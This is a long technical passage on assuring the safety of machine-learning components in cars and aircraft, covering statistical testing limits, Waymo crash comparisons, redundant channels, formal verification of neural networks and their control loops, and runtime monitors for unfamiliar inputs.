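The design domain has to be precise enough to test. For the emergency brake, it might allow speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight or street lighting, rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, and a friction coefficient of at least 0.4. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, developed a way of writing such domains as tables, because Europe's aviation regulator asks for them but gives little guidance on how to define them. They tried it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, and produced a more detailed domain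 than earlier attempts for the same use. The added detail is an improvement, but the table still leaves out any variable that nobody thought of.

The domain then determines the data requirements. Suppose the engineers distinguish four kinds of lighting, three of weather, three degrees of concealment and three postures, giving 108 combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of pedestrians in each, they need about 300 test pedestrians per combination and no misses, or 32,400 pedestrians in all. Three more properties with four values each would raise this to about two million. In practice, engineers have to decide which combinations matter. They also need separate pedestrians for training, and have to check for spurious correlations, because the detector can learn the wrong rule even from data that cover every combination.

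The National Academies committee lists the need for better tools to write and meet data requirements as its first research gap. A deeper problem is that detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the training data varying in all the directions from which something new may come, and nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

### Scenario tests

A scenario test fixes the type of situation and varies the details. For a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, engineers could vary the distance, walking speed, lighting and car speed, then run several thousand versions in a simulator and a few dozen on a test track. They also have to define what counts as a failure. At 50 km/h on dry asphalt, no car can stop within 10 metres, so a collision at that distance may be due to the chosen speed rather than the detector.

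These tests estimate pᵢ, the probability of failure given scenario i. To get a failure rate per hour, the engineers also need fᵢ, the number of times per hour that the scenario occurs:

failure rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + (rate from situations on nobody's list)

Suppose a car encounters a crossing pedestrian once every 10 hours in daylight and fails in one of every million such encounters. On unlit roads at night, it encounters one every 1,000 hours and fails in one of every 10,000 encounters. Each scenario contributes 0.1 failures per million hours, for a total of 0.2. If the operator extends its night service and unlit encounters become ten times as common, the total rises to 1.1 failures per million hours, even though the software has not changed.

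The National Academies committee proposes benchmark data sets that would divide a task into scenarios and quantify the harm possible in each. Developers would train the component to keep the risk acceptable over a range of scenario frequencies. The committee found few public data sets for any kind of safety-critical work.

Scenario tests are an efficient way to study rare events, since engineers can stage a thousand of them in a week. But they provide no information about the last term in the formula. Only operation under real conditions exposes the system to situations that nobody listed, and it does so slowly.

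### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, with each failure independent of the others. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

P(no failures in n hours) = e^(−λn)

To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent. Then λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so

λ ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n failure-free hours. A machine with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through the test. Establishing a bound of one failure in a billion hours therefore requires 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 342,000 years.

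Failures during the test raise the bound:

| Failures seen in n hours | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n |
| 2 | 6.30/n |
| 3 | 7.75/n |

One failure therefore makes the required test 58 per cent longer. The calculation also assumes that test conditions match later use and that somebody notices every failure. If failures cluster on icy mornings, a test run from May to September bounds the failure rate only for summer.

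### Ways around the 342,000 years

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, then at NASA, examined the obvious ways around the need for impractically long tests. Their requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. At that rate, a single failure would take about 1.1 million years to occur with one system on test, and 114 years with 10,000.

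A program should become more reliable each time developers fix a bug, and reliability growth models extrapolate this trend. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over five corrections. According to the model, developers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program met the target. But each successive bug causes failures more rarely, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Developers who retrain a network after each failure face the same slowdown. They also lose some of the earlier evidence, because retraining can change the network's behaviour on inputs it used to handle correctly.

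Faster testing helps in some cases. Software that handles one input a day could be tested on enough inputs in about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli saw no such time saving for flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Modern computers weaken this point, because 10,000 simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, could cover 3 billion hours in about four months. However, this would only bound the failure rate in the simulator, and a simulator whose brakes respond too quickly would repeat that error for all 3 billion hours.

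Statistical testing can still work for less extreme requirements. Showing a rate below one failure per 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing, which 100 machines could complete in under two weeks. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, engineers who only follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

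### How many miles

Road vehicles have an easier safety target than aircraft because human drivers crash so often. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would need to travel before their death rate could be compared with the American figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The first row below applies the rule of three to miles.

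| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so rate no worse than human (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be lower, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years for 275 million miles and about 500 years for 11 billion. The last row comes from

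miles = λ × (2.49 / (H − λ))²

where H is the human rate and λ the car's true rate. The constant combines 95 per cent confidence with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The distance grows rapidly as λ approaches H. For a 5 per cent improvement in the death rate it is 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. This remains true for deaths. For injuries, their calculation was less pessimistic than people usually think, because detecting a large improvement takes far fewer miles than detecting a small one. One company has since driven enough miles to test for large improvements.

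### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles driven with no human driver up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome and crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
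|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Airbag, single vehicle | 54 | 0 | −100% |
| Airbag, head-on | 13 | 9 | not significant |
| Serious injury or death, all types | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for most of these crash types. With 7 pedestrian crashes, the 95 per cent upper bound is 13, which is still 86 per cent below the human figure. With 3 serious-injury crashes, the upper bound is 7.75, which means a reduction of at least 87 per cent. Chance could explain the result for head-on crashes, however. If Waymo's cars were exactly as likely as human drivers to have a head-on crash that set off an airbag, they would have 9 or fewer about one time in six.

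The comparison may still be unfair. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes falls from 82 to about 74 per cent. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so the crash rate is higher than it would be for sober drivers in new cars. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 90 per cent lower.

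An independent analysis also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though the difference was smaller. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, also helps to explain the modest improvement in front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

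The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out two limits of that comparison. During the study, Waymo did not drive on freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, and its cars often travel empty, so there is nobody inside to injure. The empty cars probably matter less, because airbags deploy in Waymo's cars whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. But Waymo's own comparison also leaves out freeways, so the 271 million miles provide very little evidence about driving at 110 km/h. They provide none about driving in snow, which hardly ever falls in these cities.

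### Deaths, new cities and new software

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles in the first row of Kalra and Paddock's table, and a single death would raise the upper bound on its death rate to 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. The national rate is also a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads.

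Splitting the record by city leaves little evidence for each one. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which appears in the data as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a driver no safer than they are would have none about 15 per cent of the time. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22.

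Evidence from other cities helps only if the new city resembles them. Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

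New software raises the same problem over time. The 271 million miles cover many releases, and Waymo pools them because dividing them would weaken the statistics. Suppose the company replaces its driving software and the fleet covers 4 million miles a week. These are the shortest times in which a release with no failures at all could match the human rate at 95 per cent confidence:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time |
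|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |
| Any airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3.6 weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 69 weeks |

The first two rows are too optimistic, because Waymo's cars do have injury crashes, at 0.67 per million miles. Even so, an operator of this size would notice within days if a release doubled the human injury rate. But a release that introduced a rare and deadly fault could be obsolete before the fleet had driven enough miles to reveal it.

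In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher replied to Kalra and Paddock that treating every release as a complete unknown is too harsh. Nobody builds a car without precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. For example, they might think that a release causes either 0.2 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles. If they begin 90 per cent sure of the lower rate, driving 100 million miles without a death raises their confidence to 98 per cent. If they begin 50 per cent sure, the same result raises it only to 86 per cent. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the starting confidence, which has to come from something other than mileage.

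### 97 per cent and one in a billion

At 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles takes about 11 million hours. If an event never happens in that time, its rate can be bounded at roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is about the same as the American road death rate. Both figures are nearly 300 times aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so a car as safe as a human driver would still fall far short of that target.

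The National Academies committee uses this target to show how far machine learning has to go, comparing 97.0 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet test with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it also writes as 99.9999999 per cent accuracy. It concludes that existing machine-learning methods can't close the gap alone. The conclusion is reasonable, but the two numbers measure different things. The ImageNet figure is per image, while the committee gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹ rate, which in aviation normally means dangerous failures per flight hour.

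The first number, from a 2019 paper by Tan and Le, is also generous, because an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. With one guess, the same network was right about 84 per cent of the time. But ImageNet has a thousand categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and an emergency braking system doesn't need to distinguish between breeds.

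Converting the units can make the gap look larger or smaller. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 3 per cent error rate means 1,080 wrong images an hour. If every error caused an accident, the requirement would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per image. Most errors don't cause accidents, because they involve something irrelevant or last for only one image. A car might fail to brake only if the detector misses a pedestrian in ten images in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability of this would be 0.03¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. But errors in successive images are correlated. A detector that misses someone because of an unusual raincoat will probably miss them in all ten images, so the probability stays close to 3 per cent. The accuracy per image doesn't show which probability is closer to the truth, so engineers have to measure misses per encounter.

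### Two channels

The committee's own answer is to build a system that is more reliable than its parts, for example by adding radar and lidar for the occasions when the camera fails. Take two channels that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the other, such as fog or a gap in training data that both use. The probability that both fail is then

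0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 5 in 100,000. A small overlap has made the system fifty times worse, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the first term.

| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail, per million encounters |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

A third channel with the same weakness would hardly change these figures, because it would fail in the same fog.

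Testing whether the channels are independent brings back the original problem. Showing that each channel misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, but showing directly that both miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million encounters takes about 3 million. Butler and Finelli give a similar example of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true rate could be once in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse, and a test lasting a century would probably not reveal it.

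The best-known experiment suggests that it is often wrong to assume separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and that the experimenters rejected the assumption at the 99 per cent confidence level. The programs had an average failure rate of 7 in 10,000, and nobody can run the same experiment on programs that almost never fail. The result presumably applies to networks as well, since networks that two teams train on the same public images have the same gaps. A camera and a radar work on different physical principles and should share fewer failures, although using a single planning program to combine their outputs can undo the benefit.

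Engineers can avoid part of the difficulty by making the second channel so simple that it may have no faults. Suppose they are 99 per cent sure that it is perfect, and the learned channel fails once in 1,000 encounters. Then the chance that the learned channel fails and the simple one is faulty is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This multiplication is easier to defend than the earlier one, because whether the simple channel contains a fault is settled before any pedestrian appears. It is still invalid if both channels follow the same mistaken requirement, such as a definition of "pedestrian" that leaves out people in wheelchairs.

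## Proving properties of a neural network and of the system it steers

A test, however long, covers only the inputs that happened to occur in it. Formal verification aims to prove a statement about every input in a set at once:

for every x in X, f(x) is in S

Here f is the trained network, X is a set of inputs, and S is the set of outputs the engineer considers safe. For an emergency brake, X might contain every combination of a speed between 40 and 50 km/h and a distance below 10 metres, and S might contain every brake command above 90 per cent. A verification program returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside S), or no answer if it runs out of time.

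The network f is fully specified by its known weights. When a property concerns only the network and not the road, the difficulty in proving it is computational.

### Adversarial inputs

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how Szegedy and colleagues found that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a well-trained network misclassify it. Researchers call such images adversarial inputs. After this discovery, checking a few million inputs from X looked inadequate, even though it would be simpler than a proof.

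*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent example from an annual contest between verification programs. Three networks recognised German traffic signs, two of them with more than 95 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs. For each network, the test used three photographs and allowed every pixel value to change by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels, which gives 45 cases. In 36 of them, the best program found an altered image that the network misclassified. No program could prove any of the other nine safe.

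Random tests are very unlikely to hit such images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can rise by one level, fall by one or stay the same, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images. If the network classifies a million random ones correctly, then by the rule of three its error rate is below about three in a million, but up to about 10¹⁴⁶⁰ images could still be misclassified.

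Attackers calculate how each pixel affects the output, change all the pixels in the most harmful direction, and repeat. Engineers can use the same search as a test, but it can also miss counterexamples. One benchmark in the contest has 60 cases, some with counterexamples planted where they are hard to find with this search. A deliberately basic program that relied on it found none of them, while the winning program found 45.

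### Bounds for a network with two units

The simplest way to prove something about every input is to calculate with ranges instead of numbers. Take a network with one input and two units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, the most common operation in these networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), then for x between 0 and 1, y is x + (1 − x), which is always 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU term separately between 0 and 1, which places y between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

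Splitting the range of x in half gives a tighter bound. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the first unit is between 0 and 0.5 and the second between 0.5 and 1, so y is between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half gives the same bounds, which proves that y never exceeds 1.5. Splitting the range into four pieces proves y ≤ 1.25, and 128 pieces are enough to prove y ≤ 1.01. With five inputs, cutting each range into 128 would make 34 billion pieces. With the 3,072 inputs of a small image, this method is infeasible.

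Better programs carry formulas through the network. Over this range, both units receive inputs that are never negative, so the first outputs x, the second outputs 1 − x, and the sum is exactly 1 without any splitting. The trouble comes from units whose input changes sign. If x runs from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) has a bend at zero, and the program encloses it between two straight lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

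The slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. Adding the second unit gives an upper bound on y of 1.5 − x/2, which is at most 2. The lower bound is 1 − (1 − α)x, which proves only that y ≥ 0 when α = 0 but proves that y ≥ 1 when α = 1. The true range is 1 to 2, so the best slope gives exact bounds here, whereas interval arithmetic gives 0 to 3.

The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these slopes automatically in every layer. In a larger network some slack remains, so the program also branches. It picks a unit whose input can have either sign and treats each sign as a separate case, which makes the unit linear in both. In the worst case, 20 such units produce about a million cases and 300 produce about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually settle most cases early. But the problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time on the hardest examples.

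### From days to seconds

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A research version uses 45 networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs, which score the possible advice. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write rules about them. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

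In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten such rules with a program called Reluplex. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units, and split a unit into its two cases only when necessary. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the same networks, and three programs completed them all, proving the rule in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

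Eleven teams entered the 2026 contest, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94 per cent. The share falls to 91 per cent without the 1,080 cases that came from text classifiers with only 4,000 parameters each.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
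|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

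The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its cases change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 of their cases remained unresolved. The transformer and photograph benchmarks also exclude cases that a basic method could prove, so the table understates the success rate on such networks.

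Using results from the 2023 contest, the National Academies committee judged verification to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models. That still seems right for the largest models. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1 has about 70 times as many parameters as VGG-16, which dates from 2014.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. A network trained to withstand changes of 2 levels per pixel classified 84 per cent of the photographs correctly, and a program could prove its answer robust for 66 per cent. For changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of the same photographs correctly.

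Verification programs also have bugs. The fourth-place program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The second-place program, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it in two months. Wrong proofs are the hardest errors to catch. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. It may have a better method, but a program that always answered "proved" would have got the same score, because the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly every case with a known counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

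### The network in the loop

A proof about the advice from ACAS Xu does not show that two aircraft stay apart, because their separation also depends on how they respond to the advice. The next advice then depends on their new positions.

Closed-loop verification starts from a set of possible states. In each control cycle, the verifier bounds the network's commands for all the states in the set, then uses the plant's equations to compute a new set that contains every possible next state. It checks that no set includes an unsafe state.

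Overestimates can build up quickly when a program computes the range of possible errors. Suppose a network has learned the speed-control law u = −0.5x exactly, where x is the error in the car's speed, and the next error is x + u, so the error halves in each cycle. If x starts between −1 and 1 m/s, a program that keeps only the ranges of x and u would put u between −0.5 and 0.5 and compute a next error between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten cycles its range is ±58 m/s, although the true error is below 0.001 m/s. A better program writes u as −0.5x plus or minus a small approximation error e. The next speed error is then 0.5x ± e, and the approximation errors never add up to more than 2e.

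Sasaki and colleagues report how four such programs did on 12 problems in 2026. The controllers were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. In the easiest problem, a network with 20 neurons per layer keeps a car at a safe distance when the car ahead slows down. All four programs proved this for a five-second manoeuvre, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

A quadrotor problem was harder, with starting position and velocity uncertain by 0.4 units in every direction and a network that had to bring the quadrotor to the right altitude within five seconds. One program proved in 33 seconds that the network would do so. Another divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, and a third succeeded only after narrowing the starting ranges to a hundredth of their width. No program solved a spacecraft-docking problem whose equations were linear. Simulated runs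 looked stable, but the set of possible states that one program computed "explodes over time".

Training a robot's navigation network on sets of states instead of single states also cut one program's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. Overall, though, the programs settled almost exactly the same problems as in 2025.

The contest also includes a closed-loop version of aircraft collision avoidance, with four starting rates of descent. The aircraft stay far enough apart in two of the four cases if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but only in the slowest descent if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted one. The networks are the same whichever acceleration the pilot chooses, so a proof about the networks alone could not have revealed this difference.

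### The plant's equations return

Every one of these proofs needs an analytical model of the plant. In the car-following problem, the car's acceleration a obeys

da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where c is the acceleration that the network commands and v is the car's speed. The actual acceleration approaches the commanded one within a second or two, less a little for air drag. The equation contains no friction coefficient. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, no car can brake harder than about 1 m/s², but in the model the brakes deliver whatever the network orders. The proof is valid and says nothing about ice.

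Programs can also reach opposite results, each correct for its own model, because they model the network's timing differently. In a problem with a single pendulum, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three programs proved that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles in time. The fourth program can only model a network that responds continuously. Under that assumption the pendulum arrives too late, and a simulation confirms this.

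This is a problem for anyone who trained a network because the equations were incomplete. For example, O'Connell and colleagues flew a drone in a wind tunnel using a network that had learned the forces missing from the drone's equations, so a proof about that drone would need bounds on those same forces. Engineers can add an error term to the plant, and one of the 12 problems has one, limited to ±0.0001. A wider limit covers more real machines but makes the sets grow faster, the same compromise as in robust control.

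The dissertation *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* calculates the reachable states during operation from the commands that the network issues, without analysing the network itself. This removes the limit on the network's size, but the calculation still depends on a model of how the machine moves.

### Camera images

The controllers in these 12 problems receive numbers such as speed and distance. For a network that receives camera images, X should contain every image the camera could record in the stated conditions, and nobody has a formula for that set.

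A small range for each pixel is easy to specify, but the resulting set consists mostly of images with faint noise added and leaves out rain, dusk and new camera angles. The National Academies committee considers such sets useful against attackers but less relevant to changes such as weather. One benchmark in the VNN-COMP contest derives the pixel ranges from simulated camera movements in three-dimensional models of indoor scenes. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forward, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond. Programs proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6.

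A more ambitious approach, which researchers have tried on a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent everything else that might change the picture. The generator and controller together form one network with 203,000 parameters and only four inputs, so ordinary verification works again. The contest included 60 cases that each required the steering command to stay within a margin of a linear formula. Most programs settled all 60, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

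The proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. They would extend to a real taxiway only if every image from the real camera matched one that the generator produces for the same position and heading, with the two extra numbers in range. Two numbers can hardly describe every shadow, puddle and parked truck. Engineers can compare generated images with recorded ones, but this comparison is a form of testing and has the usual limits of testing.

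In a similar benchmark, one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best programs proved 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. A counterexample does not necessarily mean that the second network is wrong, because the first may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

The other option is to leave images out of the proof. Engineers assume, for instance, that the estimated distance is never wrong by more than 2 metres, prove that the controller is safe for any error up to that size, and use tests to support the 2-metre limit. Zheng and colleagues favour statistical bounds of this kind, with limits that vary with the situation, as part of the interface between perception and the rest of the software. But if a bound holds for 99 per cent of images and the errors are independent, then at ten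 images a second it has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in five seconds.

### The network that runs in the machine

Most proofs assume that the network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 64-bit format, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting first gives 1. Processors that split a long sum among many cores may add the terms in a different order from run to run.

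Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that bounds which are correct for a network computed with exact arithmetic can be wrong when the network runs on a computer that rounds its calculations. They altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on this rounding. Its accuracy was 98 per cent on some combinations of hardware and software and 0.1 per cent on others. All eight verification programs they tried, including two from the CROWN family, missed some of these alterations.

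Rounding has an effect this large only in a sabotaged network. In an ordinary one, it shifts the outputs slightly, and engineers can probably allow for this by proving the property with a margin to spare. The organisers of VNN-COMP had to deal with these small shifts because a counterexample very close to the boundary might violate the property on one computer and not on another. They checked every counterexample with fixed software versions. If one came within 0.0001 of violating the property, they gave points to the program that found it but did not count a rival's proof as wrong.

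Szász and colleagues expect that a proof meant to protect against sabotage will have to assume the exact precision, rounding and order of operations used by the machine's computer. Fixed-point arithmetic may be easier to handle because its rounding error is bounded. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point arithmetic in proofs based on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

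### When the assumptions hold

Suppose engineers prove that a car at 50 km/h always stops for a stationary pedestrian 30 metres ahead. They assume a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, a distance estimate within 2 metres of the truth and brakes that respond within 0.1 seconds. Under these assumptions, the car travels at most 1.4 metres before the brakes respond and 24.6 metres while braking, which leaves a 4-metre margin for the 2-metre error in the distance estimate. If the proof is sound and the software runs as modelled, a collision in this scenario requires one of the assumptions to fail. No number of successful test stops could establish that, because some combinations of speed, distance and friction would always remain untested.

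Zheng and colleagues stress that a verified property is useful in practice only when engineers connect it to the system's requirements and to assumptions about its surroundings. In this example, the connection also lets engineers test the assumptions instead of the collision rate. Showing directly that the car hits fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a collision, while the assumptions are often easier to check. Engineers can measure the brake delay at every stop at a traffic light and the distance error at every parked car of known position. Friction is the exception, because ordinary braking provides little information about how much grip is left.

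## Detecting inputs the component was not trained for

Engineers can check a network's distance estimates against parked cars at known positions. But when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the software has only the estimate, so it needs some sign of whether the network can handle the current image. Hartsell and colleagues warned in 2019 that finite training data leave situations in which a component may fail unnoticed. To detect these situations, they suggested a runtime monitor, which they called "assurance monitoring", whose warning would let another controller take over.

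### What a monitor can measure

The signal that takes the least computation is the network's own confidence. A classifier typically computes a score for each category and converts the scores to percentages with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for car, pedestrian and cyclist become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The percentages for these three categories always add up to 100, even if the camera records a mattress, which belongs to none of them.

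Confidence can even rise as inputs become less like the training data. In a network built from ReLU units, moving an input further from the training data in one direction eventually makes the scores grow in proportion to the distance. As the gaps between the scores widen, the top percentage rises, so scores of 10, 5 and 0 give 99.3 per cent for the first category. Confidence still carries some information, because the top percentage tends to be higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified or out-of-distribution ones (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020, *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*). But the overlap is large, and one network classified a pug as a swing with 95 per cent confidence.

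A second signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. On a clear day, five such networks might estimate the distance to an obstacle as 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 metres. In a dust storm, their estimates might be 18, 27, 30, 41 and 52 metres. A wide spread is good evidence that the training data did not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that they did, because all five networks have the same gaps in their training data. If people standing in the road were rare in that data, all five may confidently miss the same person. An ensemble of five also needs five times as much computing as a single network.

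The third option is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Comparing pixels is nearly useless, and searching the whole training set for similar images at every frame would take too much time and memory. Cai and Koutsoukos instead trained a second network on the component's training images, and tried two designs. The first, a variational autoencoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers and tries to reconstruct it from them. It reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so the reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an image is. The second, deep support vector data description (SVDD), learns to map all training images close to one central point, and uses an image's squared distance from that point as the measure.

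### Ranking a new input against 99 others

A strangeness score of 340 means nothing until someone knows which scores are normal. Conformal anomaly detection supplies the comparison:

1. Set aside 99 calibration inputs from normal operation, none of which the monitor's network has trained on.
2. Compute the strangeness of each.
3. During operation, compute the strangeness of the new input.
4. Compute p = (number of calibration inputs at least as strange + 1)/100.
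5. Raise an alarm if p is 0.05 or less.

If two calibration inputs are at least as strange as the new one, p is 3/100, or 0.03, and the monitor raises an alarm.

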